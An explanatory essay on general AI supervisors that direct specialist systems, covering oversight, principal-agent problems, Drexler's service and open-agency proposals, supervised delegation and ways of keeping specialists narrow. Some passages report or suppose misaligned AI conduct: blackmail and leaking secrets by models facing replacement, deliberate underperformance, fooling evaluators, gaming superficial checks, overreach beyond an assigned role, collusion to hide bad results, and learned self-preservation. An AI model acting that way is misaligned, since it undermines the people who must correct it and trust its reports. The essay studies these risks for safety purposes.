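# Supervising specialised AI systems with a general AI: how it is done and what oversight requires

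## What it means for a general AI to supervise specialised systems

In a supervised AI hierarchy, one general AI system directs several others. People set a goal, and the general system, or *supervisor*, divides it into parts, assigns them, judges the results and combines them. Engineers often call the supervisor an orchestrator or a lead agent. The systems it directs are called *specialists* because each receives a single kind of task, even if it could do others. Several AI research tools already work this way, and the engineer Eric Drexler has proposed getting the benefits of very capable AI from many specialised services instead of one all-purpose agent. The arrangement lets people hand over work that is too large or too technical for them to do themselves, so they also see less of how it gets done.

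The pattern is modelled on a research team. *AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (Seal, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the supervisor receives a task, breaks it into sub-tasks that suit the available experts, hands them over, collects the results and repeats the process if necessary. The specialists connect only to the supervisor, so every message passes through it. Seal and colleagues consider this a weakness, because the messages fill the supervisor's context window (the amount of text a language model can take in at once). They contrast it with a swarm, in which every agent can communicate with every other. Routing every message through the supervisor also gives people who oversee the system one place to look, but they may never learn what the supervisor leaves out. *Accelerating Drug Discovery Through Agentic AI* (2025) presents Tippy, a laboratory-automation system whose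 supervisor is also the main point of contact for the human researchers.

A *principal* is a person or system that another acts for and takes instructions from. A system can have several principals at once. The AI company Anthropic lists three kinds for its model Claude: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. In a hierarchy, the supervisor's principals are people, and the supervisor is the specialists' principal.

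### An invented drug-discovery programme

The following programme is invented. A small research institute wants a drug against a bacterium that no longer responds to existing antibiotics, and it sets up a general language model as supervisor over four specialists:

- a literature reader, which searches papers and patents for what is known about an enzyme the bacterium needs;
- a protein-structure predictor, which takes the enzyme's sequence and returns its three-dimensional shape;
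- an experiment planner, which designs tests and orders them from an automated laboratory, spending money and materials as it does so;
- a statistics analyst, which works out from the laboratory's measurements whether a compound had an effect.

The reader, the planner and the analyst run on the same general model as the supervisor. The structure predictor is a separate system that works only on proteins.

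The system has two human principals. The programme director sets the goal and the budget and can change or end either. The laboratory head decides which experiments may run and can halt them. Funders and future patients have a stake in the outcome but do not instruct the system.

Suppose the director asks for compounds worth testing in animals. The supervisor has the reader identify which parts of the enzyme other groups have tried to block, sends the enzyme's sequence to the predictor, and passes both answers to the planner, which orders tests on a first batch of compounds from a commercial library. The analyst reads the measurements. The supervisor drops most of the batch, asks for a second round of tests on the rest, and eventually reports to the director.

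Real systems come close to this. Tippy's supervisor coordinates separate agents for chemistry, laboratory work, data analysis and reports. MADDIE, built at Ohio State University by Liu, Averly and colleagues (*MADDIE*, 2026), has an orchestrator and four workers that find candidate molecules, improve them, plan how to make them and evaluate them. Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025) describes a "virtual lab" in which a human researcher gives a problem to an AI principal investigator, which then decides what expertise the project needs. For a project on COVID-19 vaccines, it created agents for immunology, computational biology and machine learning, alongside the critic that every project gets.

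### Decomposition, tool calls and delegation

*Decomposition* means splitting a goal into smaller tasks. A supervisor can do this without setting any other system to work. In a *tool call*, the supervisor sends a program a fixed kind of input and gets back a fixed kind of output. For example, it might send the enzyme's sequence to the structure predictor. *Delegation* means handing over a task along with some authority to decide how to do it. If the supervisor asks the planner to spend less than $5,000 finding out whether compound 12 kills the bacterium, the planner chooses the strains, the doses and the number of repeats.

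*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, draws much the same distinction. It treats delegation as more than decomposition because delegation also assigns responsibility and authority, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. The paper normally excludes tasks simple enough for a software subroutine, though at one point it allows that an advanced agent could "delegate" to a specialist model with no notable agency. Under the definitions above, that is a tool call. The distinction is worth keeping because errors in a tool call show up in its input or output, both of which the supervisor has, whereas a delegation can go wrong in the choices made between input and output, which the supervisor may never see.

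*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) recounts an older theory behind this, in which Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone analysed delegation as one agent's reliance on another for an action or a goal. Its levels range from mere reliance to cases where the second agent agrees to take on the action or goal. The supervisor relies on the structure predictor roughly as a nurse relies on a thermometer, whereas the planner takes on a goal.

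A specialist that chooses its own steps and uses tools is a *sub-agent*. The planner is a sub-agent, but the structure predictor is only a specialist. Sub-agents can lengthen the chain of delegation. Tomašev and colleagues note that the recipient of a coarse request may have to break it down further, and it may then delegate some of the parts.

### Narrow by ability and narrow by assignment

Calling a specialist "narrow" can mean two different things. A specialist is *narrow by ability* if it lacks the knowledge or skill to do much outside its specialty. AlphaFold, the protein-structure model that Stanford's virtual scientists use as a tool, is narrow in this sense because it could not book a flight or write a persuasive email, whatever its instructions. So is DiffSMol, one of the systems that Liu and colleagues compare with MADDIE. It takes the shape of a molecule known to bind to a protein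 and generates new molecules to match, and it cannot accept any other kind of request.

A specialist is *narrow by assignment* if it is a general model given instructions to do one task and the tools for that task. MADDIE's orchestrator and its four workers, including the Synthesizer, which plans how to make a molecule, all run on the general language model Qwen3-30B and differ only in their instructions and tools. Stanford's immunology agent is also narrow by assignment. It is a language model in the role of an immunologist, and it exists because the AI principal investigator decided that the project needed one.

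The first kind of system cannot do other tasks, while the second is only instructed not to. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks and found an example of overreach in ChatDev, which imitates a software company. An agent in the role of chief product officer sometimes made decisions that belonged to the chief executive. The models in that study are old and the overreach was harmless, but better models do not remove the cause, since a more capable model has more abilities outside its role. In the invented programme, a literature reader with web access and a means of payment could fill in a supplier's order form it came across, but the structure predictor could not, whatever access it had.

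Lawyers have long recognised that people can have more power than they are permitted to use. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a law article, cites the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that people who hold power on another's behalf are allowed to use it for only some of the purposes it could serve. Similarly, a general model in a small role can always do more than the role permits.

A system that is narrow by ability can still be unsafe, and there can be good reasons to use one that is narrow only by assignment. A structure predictor can return a wrong shape with high confidence, and people can misuse a correct one. A literature reader built on a general model may notice that a paper's statistics do not support its conclusion, which a keyword search cannot do. Many systems also mix the two kinds. MADDIE's workers are general models, but they call on programs that only estimate how tightly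 a molecule binds or how toxic it might be. It therefore makes little sense to call a whole hierarchy narrow, and anyone assessing one has to examine each component.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists and lawyers use the term *principal-agent problem* for cases where a principal hands work to an agent whose aims differ from the principal's own, and cannot fully see what the agent knows or does. Adverse selection arises from information that is hidden before the work begins, such as how competent a job candidate is. Once the work is under way, the agent's actions may also be hidden, and an employee may work less hard than the employer believes. Economists call this moral hazard. The agency loss is the gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the one they got.

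Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that supervisors at every level of a hierarchy of AI systems cannot fully monitor the level below. People cannot watch everything an AI supervisor does because watching takes time, and past some point it takes longer than doing the task. An AI supervisor can keep watching for longer, but its context window cannot hold everything its sub-agents have read and written, and it cannot interpret another model's internal computations. Rauba and colleagues answer the objection that a better supervisor could read everything by arguing that there would be little reason to delegate if monitoring took no time or effort.

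The losses also pass downwards. If the supervisor takes "find a compound that kills the bacterium" to mean "find a compound that scores well on the laboratory's standard test", a planner that follows the supervisor's instructions correctly will still not do what the director wanted. If the planner notices the discrepancy, it may not be clear whom it should tell. *Governing AI Agents* raises as an open question whether sub-agents should disclose problems only to the AI that appointed them or also to the human at the top, who usually knows least.

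Researchers disagree about how far AI agents have aims of their own. Rauba and colleagues think the evidence is already strong, and point to experiments in which models facing replacement resorted to blackmail and leaked secrets. Tomašev and colleagues write that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but grant that models in controlled settings have underperformed on purpose and recognised when they were being evaluated. For someone setting up a hierarchy, this dispute matters less than it might seem. An objective that omits something the director cares about leads the system away from the director's aims even without scheming, and information is hidden from the director in either case.

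The remedies apply less well to AI agents than the diagnosis does. An employer can offer a bonus, and a court can fine a dishonest broker, but *Governing AI Agents* expresses doubt that payments and penalties would change how an AI agent behaves. Rauba and colleagues are more hopeful about designing rules and rewards for AI agents, but they only list mechanisms to investigate and don't test any of them.

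*Span of control*, a term Tomašev and colleagues take from management research, is the number of subordinates that one overseer can supervise with an acceptable error rate. It depends on the task. A director who can follow one supervisor and four specialists may be unable to follow forty systems. *Nested oversight* is a chain in which people oversee the first system and each system oversees the next, more capable one. It differs from an ordinary chain of command, where the most general system usually directs the specialists.

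### Three separate questions

Supervising specialised systems with a general AI raises three separate questions: whether the hierarchy produces good work, whether the supervisor can tell good work from bad, and whether people can correct the whole system. Discussions of these systems often treat the three as one, usually because the first has a good answer.

Output is the easiest of the three to measure. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a lead agent with sub-agents beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research evaluation. It also explains that the lead agent waited for each batch of sub-agents to finish and could not steer them in the meantime. Anthropic presented this as an engineering bottleneck, and it does not mean that people could not shut the service down. But nobody could have learned from the 90.2% gain that the lead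 agent lacked this control.

MADDIE shows how good results can leave the supervisor's judgement untested. Liu and colleagues ran it on 50 protein targets, where it beat every rival by a wide margin, and found that the orchestrator contributed more to this than any worker did. A molecule counted as a success if it passed eight computed tests, including a binding score, three estimates of toxicity and a check on whether software could find a way to make it. The last check used the same method as MADDIE's own Synthesizer. If that method misses some kind of flaw, the system will propose molecules with the flaw and the test will pass them. The Stanford team had a more independent test of the virtual lab's designs. Human colleagues made them in a physical laboratory and found that they bound tightly to the virus.

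Cemri and colleagues found checking failures inside the hierarchy. One system wrote a chess program that passed its reviewers' superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but did not follow the rules of chess. Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that several systems make on the same cases, so that one does not catch another's. They are a clear risk in the invented programme, where the supervisor and three of the specialists share a model. *Collusion* is cooperation between systems against the interest of the principal who relies on them to check or compete with one another. It would be collusion if the planner botched an experiment and the analyst agreed to leave out the bad readings, but a correlated error if both overlooked the same fault.

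Good judgement does not guarantee good work either. A supervisor might correctly reject every compound its specialists propose and end the year without a usable one. The quality of its judgement will also vary by task. Tomašev and colleagues point out that mathematical proofs and formally verified code are easier to check than open-ended research. The supervisor can rerun the analyst's calculations in seconds, but it may need a laboratory experiment to test the enzyme's predicted shape.

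The third question is about *oversight*, which is the ability to see what a system does, judge it, and intervene in time. *Governing AI Agents* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people cannot step in before it is complete. A system is *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown and does not work to prevent them. A hierarchy is *controllable* if its human principals can still redirect, correct or stop it as a whole. A hierarchy may not be controllable even if every system in it is corrigible. Suppose the director shuts down the supervisor on a Friday evening and it complies at once. The planner has received no such instruction, so the forty experiments it still has in the laboratory's queue run all weekend.

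People can also have the power to correct a system without knowing when to use it. Stanford's virtual lab keeps a transcript of every meeting so that researchers can follow the work and redirect it. James Zou, who led the project, estimates that the team intervenes about 1% of the time, and says that the agents have held hundreds of discussions by the time he has had his morning coffee. The low figure may mean either that the agents rarely needed correcting or that nobody had time to read the transcripts.

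## Proposals to build general ability from specialised systems

A design that builds general ability from specialised systems has to settle what coordinates those systems and which decisions stay with people. Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services uses some services to coordinate others and leaves strategy to people. In his later open agency model, separate systems propose, criticise and carry out plans, and people choose between them. Supervised delegation puts one general AI in charge of the specialised systems but limits its goals to the tasks people give it. According to a more recent hypothesis, general ability may appear in a network of agents without anyone having designed it.

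### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services. He pointed out that people value AI systems for what they do, such as designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient. He was arguing against the view that then dominated AI safety research, in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives as a single agent that can do any task, improves itself and pursues goals in the world.

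A service delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. In Drexler's example, a translation system might draw on extensive knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, but its task is only to turn one text into another. Training it hard for both quality and efficiency penalises computation spent on anything else.

No fixed set of services covers every task, so Drexler's proposal depends on services that develop new ones. They interpret a request, suggest an implementation, ask for clarification, build and test the system, monitor it in use and upgrade it. Together, the services can take on any task, although no single service can. Drexler calls this "comprehensive", his equivalent of the "general" in AGI. He also keeps development separate from use. A translation system, for example, does not contain the machinery for building AI systems, so it stays fixed while people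 test it. AI improves through a research process rather than inside an agent that rewrites itself.

Drexler sketches how such a collection might find the right service for a task. Deep-learning systems already represent images, sentences and products as vectors, which are lists of numbers that place similar things close together. Tasks and services could have vectors too. If *q* is the vector for a task and *k* the vector for a service, their cosine similarity, *q·k* / (|*q*||*k*|), is close to 1 when they match well and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The task would go to the services with the highest scores. If none scored well, the task would go to a development service, which covers a wider range of tasks but takes longer because it first has to gather data and train a system.

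If the invented drug programme had to predict whether a compound harms the kidneys but had only a predictor of liver damage, that predictor would be the nearest match, and a development service might retrain it on kidney data. Drexler noted that the retailer Alibaba already used this kind of search to recommend products from billions, so scale is probably not the obstacle. It is less clear whether a close match would perform well. Drexler expected that it would with suitable training, but he offered this as a direction for experiments.

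Drexler's chapter on engineering design describes what the top-level systems would do. A conversational interface turns the client's words and sketches into an informal description of what they want. Another component turns that into a technical specification, and the core of the system generates, simulates and scores candidate designs. People say what they want built, answer questions about it and choose between the results. Drexler argues that this oversight does not slow the work down, because finding out what people want is part of designing something for them. None of the components has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world.

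The case for building AI this way rests on four premises:

1. Large tasks divide into bounded ones.
2. Services that each do a bounded task can together match a single general agent.
3. A system that consists of bounded services need not pursue unbounded goals.
4. People can keep the strategic decisions without falling behind competitors who give them up.

If all four hold, people can have the benefits of very capable AI without building an AGI agent, and have little reason to build one.

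### Do large tasks divide into bounded ones?

Drexler's test case is biomedical research. He quotes the researcher Nate Soares, who imagined a superintelligent system with the task of curing cancer and noted that the goal did not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler answers that developers are unlikely to treat cancer research as one task. The work is divided among people who develop techniques, run experiments, allocate money or review competing proposals, and AI systems could take over these jobs step by step. Law and institutional rules typically require people to oversee clinical use and experiments on living subjects. No machine needs a definition of human welfare, because none has a task that broad. In the invented programme, for example, the planner only has to find out whether compound 12 kills the bacterium.

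The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubts that all difficult work can be divided up like this. When writing his critique, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time, and the impression changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. Ngo accepts that an AI system may have modules, but he thinks it is uncompetitive to require that people specify, or even understand, what each module does. Without that requirement, he observes, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service.

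Drexler argues that a complex task keeps its structure when a single system does it, because the system has to reproduce that structure internally, where nobody can see it. This is a fair point, but it does not answer Ngo's objection, which is about whether people can find a division of the task that they understand and that works nearly as well. The answer probably varies with the work, since drug testing had such a division long before AI, unlike writing a critique.

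### Can assembled services match a single agent?

Drexler argues that specialisation is useful in AI for the same reasons that it is useful in human organisations. In one of his examples, a 2017 translation system, a managing component passed fragments of sentences to a few of its thousands of small networks. The networks all had the same design and specialised during training, each in some peculiar feature of the text. The example supports division of labour, but it also supports Ngo's view, since no engineer chose the specialities.

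Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, draws a different lesson from deep learning. Systems that learn a task end to end, from raw input to final result, have tended to beat systems assembled from separately designed stages. He cites computer vision and language processing, and thought robotics was going the same way. He therefore expected a single general agent to eventually outperform services at most tasks, though he expected services to come first because they need less computing power. Ngo adds that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to build those faculties once, in a system that also learns new tasks quickly.

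Drexler replied to Shah by email that the apparent advantage of a single agent comes from "an illusion of simplicity", because the mechanism is still there but hidden inside the agent. He later argued, more convincingly, that the finding that simple systems beat complicated ones concerns how to build and train models, and that people can still divide up the work they give to a model. One general model can then fill every role, with a different prompt for each.

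The exchange led Shah to separate the question of whether advanced systems will be modular or integrated from the question of whether integrated systems will pursue long-term goals. He still disagreed with Drexler about integration, but thought it reasonable to predict that integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks and not search broadly for long-term plans. Drexler could therefore be wrong about efficiency and still be right about safety, although Shah remained worried that training might produce a system with aims of its own.

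### Can bounded parts form an unbounded whole?

Drexler relies on the structural difference between one agent with one goal and a set of services, some of which compete with or criticise others. He does not claim that this difference guarantees safety. He concedes that coupled services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, that the conditions for avoiding this need more study, and that there is no clear line between agents and other systems.

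In a comment on Shah's summary, Wei Dai suggested that building general ability might take little more than connecting a service that makes plans to a service that carries them out, and connecting both to the internet. The planner would be bounded, since it takes a request and returns a plan, but limiting its running time would not limit what the plan contains. A plan to cure cancer, for example, could include deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah replied that the dangerous aims would then belong to the plan rather than the planner, which should make them easier to find and fix. Wei Dai had already granted that a person could read the plan and reject it, but imagined a developer in a hurry removing the part that makes plans readable. Peter McCluskey thought that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a request.

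Both replies make safety depend on how people use the system. A designer can cap the planner's running time in software, but whether the plan stays bounded depends on what people ask for and whether they read the answer.

Ngo also sees a danger in the overseer that combines the services. To handle arbitrary new tasks, it would need broad knowledge and great skill at planning. It would also have to carry out complicated plans for as long as they took, so its task would have no natural time limit. If it had goals of its own, it could use the services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether such an assembly can compete. The objection matters for supervised hierarchies because the overseer Ngo describes is a more capable version of the supervisor in one.

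### Will people keep the strategic decisions?

Drexler distinguishes tactical decisions from strategic ones. In missile defence or high-frequency trading, human decisions take too long, and competition pushes people to hand control to machines. In strategy, quality matters more than speed, and an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose among. A strategy chosen slowly can still be carried out quickly. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, but that strategy provides for an almost immediate counterstrike. Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority, because giving it up would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits.

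This only works if advisers present the options without manipulation, and Drexler proposes a way to train for that. Suppose plan A is worth 10 to the client if adopted, but the client adopts it only half the time. Plan B is worth 6, and flattering presentation gets it adopted 95% of the time. If a rejected plan is worth nothing, A yields 5 on average and B yields 5.7, so an adviser trained on actual results learns to push B. Drexler would instead train the adviser on what a plan is worth given that the client adopts it. Plan A then scores 10 and plan B scores 6, and persuasion adds no reward. He warns that the incentive to manipulate returns if developers compete to produce the advice that people like best.

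Ngo expects companies to remove people anyway, for efficiency. He sees no reason to keep a chief executive who cannot improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it. The company's narrow systems might then merge into one that takes decisions and acts, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it a more relevant threat than others. Some users will also want autonomous agents, such as one that earns money for its owner with almost no supervision, even if a set of services could do the same productive work.

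As Drexler argues, people can stay in charge of strategy without slowing things down much, but they may not exercise judgement. He allows that a decision maker under time pressure could scan a menu of options and make a quick gut choice. Someone who always does this keeps the authority to decide but contributes little to the decisions.

### Open agency and role architectures

In 2023, after general language models had become widely available, Drexler proposed the *open agency* model, which divides planning, deciding and acting among separate systems instead of giving them all to a single agent. People prompt several generative models with a goal, and the models produce different plans. Other models criticise the plans and help to select one, and further agents carry it out under schedules, budgets and rules of accountability. Most of the plans are discarded, which loses little because a model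 can write another in seconds.

In Drexler's proposal, people choose the plan, and AI systems evaluate and explain the options. The plan has to be readable because other systems must act on it, and a poorly explained plan should probably be rejected. Drexler does not require that people be able to follow every message between the models that draft and test it. People then review the plan in stages and revise it as results come in, so that no single mistake does much damage. The models only need to do roughly what people want most of the time.

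In the wider pattern, called a *role architecture*, models fill defined roles with set inputs and a limited range of actions. By default, each task starts with no memory of earlier ones. The same general model can propose in one role and criticise in another, and can also help design the roles. The invented drug programme would need some rearranging to work like this. Several copies of the model would propose batches of compounds to test, others would look for flaws, and the programme director would pick a batch. The planner would then order only those tests, within a budget, and the director would see the results before choosing the next batch.

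The top level of this design is mostly a procedure, so no general AI has to run the whole project as the supervisor does in the original programme. However, the director has to make decisions more often. Unlike in the 2019 proposal, a specialist is usually narrow only because it has been assigned a narrow role. Drexler relies on separate roles and competing critics to make up for this, and argues that collusion between them would be fragile.

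An open agency is easier to redirect because each task comes with a goal set from outside and a person approves the plan. Automating that approval to save time would remove most of this advantage. Having many parts is not enough to make a system easy to redirect. Corporations and totalitarian regimes also have many parts, and their goals can be very hard to change.

### Supervised delegation

Jaan Tallinn and Richard Ngo expect some future AI systems to be general, and they try to limit the goals of such a system instead of dividing it up. They argue that a tool does what its interface allows, which is too rigid for work such as running a company. A fully autonomous AI, in their view, would acquire goals in training and pursue them for as long as it ran. Under *supervised delegation*, which lies between the two, the AI decides for itself how to do a task but has no lasting goals outside the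 tasks people have given it.

Tallinn and Ngo call such a system an aligned delegate if it tries to do only what its principal intends, within the scope of those tasks. The scope comes from ordinary language, which the delegate must interpret as a sensible person would. It must not do anything the principal tells it not to do, even if it believes it understands the principal's interests better. It may, however, refuse an illegal or unethical instruction. Tallinn and Ngo accept the drawbacks that a delegate will not do its user unrequested favours or actively prevent the user from making a series of bad choices. They regard both limits as features because these mark a boundary short of full autonomy.

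An aligned delegate naturally belongs at the top of a hierarchy. As supervisor of the drug programme, it could choose compounds and assign tests, but it would not start work on a second bacterium just because that seemed worthwhile. People would set the tasks and their limits. They would also keep evaluating the delegate after release, and developers would use these evaluations in further training. Users would report when it had acted without instructions or gone beyond the task, and it would score lower for this even when the result was welcome. Tallinn and Ngo think such overreach is much easier to spot than the long-term consequences of an action.

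Training may not produce the intended motive. In one thought experiment, an AI learns to follow instructions in a virtual world full of traps. Avoiding the traps helps it finish its tasks, so it might come to value survival for its own sake, and developers could not tell from its scores. They could counter this by sometimes ordering it into a trap and rewarding it for going, but they will not think of every such side effect. A system may also learn to fool its evaluators. In one experiment, a robot hand meant to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

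Drexler's designs limit a system through its tasks and connections, while supervised delegation relies on what the system is trying to do, so its structure provides no further barrier if the training fails. The two approaches combine well, though. A designer who needs a general supervisor could train it as a delegate and still divide planning, criticism and execution among other systems.

### General ability that nobody designed

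A modular system normally has a designer, who can build in safeguards. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) are more concerned about general ability that arises without a designer. Their *patchwork AGI hypothesis* is that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. In their example of a financial report, one agent orchestrates the work, another finds market news and company filings, another extracts the revenue and income figures, and another runs code to analyse the trend. Together they can do a financial analysis that none of them could do alone. With enough agents covering enough kinds of task, such a network might match the range of tasks a person can do.

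Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to persist for economic reasons, since the most capable model costs too much for the vast majority of jobs and businesses often settle for a cheaper one. Standard communication protocols let agents discover and use one another's skills. Part of the case is now out of date. In December 2025, they noted that most models failed at software tasks that take a person three hours, but leading models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This makes it more likely that general ability will arrive in a single model first. The concern about networks remains, because better models also make networks more capable. *From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026, describes a later stage at which many AGI agents together form a superintelligence.

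The change could be gradual, or it could come suddenly when someone adds a better orchestrator to an existing network. Tomašev and colleagues think it might even happen without an orchestrator, if agents borrow or buy skills from each other. People could also become components of the system. If the agents set the objectives and used human experts only for narrow or physical jobs, the whole would still count as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. That would reverse Drexler's arrangement, with people doing bounded tasks and the system deciding the strategy.

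General ability that emerges in a group of agents might not be noticed, because developers mostly test models and agents one at a time. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) models how agents settle into different roles. In this model, an operator can get agents to divide labour in a coordinated way just by improving how messages travel between them. The individual agents don't change, so testing them separately misses the group's new ability. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the same problem with safety audits, where every agent might pass even though the group has abilities that no audit covered. Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

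The hypothesis is still a forecast, and the support for it here is theoretical. But it implies that anyone who runs a hierarchy, even a much smaller one, should test the whole system, and retest it after changing the orchestrator, even if no specialist has changed.

### What the general models of 2025 and 2026 have changed

Drexler's forecast of how people would organise AI work has held up well. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), he writes that systems with several components have become dominant and that orchestration has become central. He is judging his own forecast, but Anthropic's research system and MADDIE both fit it. In Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also credits him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first arrive as a set of interacting services.

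Drexler was less successful in predicting the components. In 2019 he envisaged a specialised system for each specialised service, with only the whole collection having general ability. General language models now translate, write code and answer medical questions, and one model can fill every role in a hierarchy. Drexler has acknowledged that this significantly weakens his argument that a single general system would be harder to build than a set of services, though he does not think it decisive. He also accepts that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought, and that people will probably build them.

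Shah and Ngo were therefore more nearly right about models, but dividing the work still helps. Anthropic got better results by adding sub-agents, with general models in every role. Research questions split easily into separate searches, so the result is weak evidence about work like Ngo's critique, where the parts depend on each other throughout.

The premise about bounded goals now looks weaker. Drexler wrote that optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". That is plausible for a protein-structure predictor, but less so for a general model that has only been assigned a narrow task. Drexler has since pointed out that language models have no built-in goals but readily take on the character of an agent that has them, including the power-seeking machines of fiction. The blackmail experiments that Rauba and colleagues cite suggest that assigning such a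 model a narrow task is not enough to keep it to that task.

It is still unclear whether people will keep making the strategic decisions, and building better models cannot resolve this. In Stanford's virtual lab, people still pose the problem but seldom intervene afterwards. This is consistent with both Drexler's forecast that people would keep their authority and Ngo's forecast that they would be less and less involved in the work.

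## Keeping a specialist narrow

A general model with a narrow assignment keeps all its other abilities. To narrow the abilities themselves, a developer has to control what the system knows. This is simple for a program that only processes proteins. It is much harder for a system that has to learn a whole field, because whatever lets it learn one field will probably let it learn others. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) proposed a way to control what a system knows, four years before his *Comprehensive AI Services*. He assumed that AI systems could already build better AI systems, that nobody could read their internals, and that people would use them anyway.

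### Drexler's procedure

The procedure starts with what Drexler calls distillation, which reduces a capable system to its ability to learn. One AI system rewrites another to be as small as possible while still able to pass a broad set of tests after suitable teaching.

Size here means *description length*, the number of symbols needed to specify a system completely. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a short description, because a simple rule generates them, but the only way to specify a million random digits is to list them. If *L(A)* is a learner *A*'s description length and *s(A)* is its test score after teaching, distillation looks for the *minimum description length* (MDL) learner, the one with the smallest *L(A)* whose *s(A)* reaches the pass mark. Drexler left open exactly how to measure *L*, but suggested describing the learner in a high-level programming language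 with a library of ready-made algorithms.

This measure excludes facts that no rule can predict. Chinese vocabulary, like the random digits, takes up a lot of space, and the learner need not start with it because a teacher can supply it later. The same is true of most of biology and history, and of plans to act in the outside world, which depend on particular facts about it. The learner would keep mainly mathematics, logic and general methods of learning. Drexler gives the example of infants, who can learn a language without knowing any of its words at the start.

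An untrustworthy system might hide a plan inside machinery that the learner needs. Drexler replies that distillation would replace that machinery with something more compact, and that people can discard a needlessly complicated structure without understanding it. But an AI system does the replacing, so this is reassuring only if that system is not the source of the plan. Drexler therefore suggests going back, if necessary, to a version saved before there was any cause for concern, and adding distillation steps from there.

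The next step is *knowledge metering*, controlling and recording the information that goes into the learner. Copies of the learner receive general lessons in how to learn, and then each copy studies a different specialty. Since the learner started with almost no knowledge, an overseer can audit what a copy knows by checking its lessons, without interpreting its internal workings. A second distillation after teaching can remove whatever the specialty does not require, including the ability to keep learning.

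A specialist that designs parts for many clients might also gradually learn a good deal about the world from their orders. To prevent this, developers save a *checkpoint* of the specialist's state once its teaching is complete and restart it from that checkpoint for every task. If past results are worth keeping, a separate component can store them in a catalogue, in a standard technical form, for the specialist to look up during later tasks.

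Drexler also fixes the format of each specialist's inputs and outputs, for example as mathematical expressions or engineering specifications. An interface specialist discusses the task with people in a limited part of ordinary language and translates for the engineering specialists, so no system needs to know both engineering and the client's language. Drexler considers splitting up a task to be a specialty too, so the component that does it could also be narrow.

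### What the procedure cannot bound

Controlling what a learner is taught does not determine what it can infer. Drexler acknowledges that the limits of inference are sometimes clear, as nobody can derive a vocabulary from geometry. But he says they may be "extraordinarily hard to judge" when informal knowledge of the world is involved.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) shows how this can happen. GPT-3.5 was trained on about 25,000 examples giving the distances and directions between known cities and five places identified only by number. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the numbered place, and the distances contained deliberate errors. After training, the model could often name the places and answer questions about their food, although the examples never named them (Paris, for instance, appeared only as City 50337). Such inference was unreliable, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.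 Both models already knew a lot of geography, which a metered learner might not. The result is therefore more of a warning about removing single facts from broad training data than about teaching one narrow field to a model that starts with no knowledge.

Drexler also accepted in 2015 that safe parts can form a risky system, so these techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves. He later accepted the same about services. He notes that circuit design and strategic planning lie on the same continuum of ways to find means to an end.

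### How present systems confine their sub-agents

Most sub-agents, including MADDIE's workers, have not had their training restricted in this way. They are confined only by their instructions, the material in their context and the tools they are permitted to call. Some systems also give a sub-agent an empty context at the start of each task. This is a weak form of checkpoint and restart, because the checkpoint already contains everything the model learned in training.

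| Confinement | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Stored facts and plans that learning does not require | Whatever the learner acquires afterwards |
| Metered or filtered training data | Most direct knowledge of the missing field | Inference from related fields, mislabelled sources, facts that arrive with a task |
| Restart from a checkpoint | Memory of earlier tasks inside the system | Everything learned before the checkpoint, and notes stored elsewhere |
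| Fixed formats | Requests and answers that do not fit | Harmful answers that do fit, such as the structure of a poison |
| Instructions | Nothing for certain, though they make other behaviour less likely | All the model's abilities |
| Limited context | Use of private facts that the model has no other way to get | General knowledge, and guesses from what it does see |
| Limited tools | Direct actions for which it has no tool | Misuse of the tools it has, and influence on whoever reads its output |

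A missing tool is a much firmer barrier than an instruction, because it holds however badly the specialist misreads its task.

### Does leaving out a topic keep a model ignorant of it?

Developers can also limit what a model knows without Drexler's distillation, by removing a topic from its pretraining text. In the best-known test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and others on text without documents that might concern biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The filtered models did no better than chance on biothreat questions when they could not compare the possible answers, and their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer.

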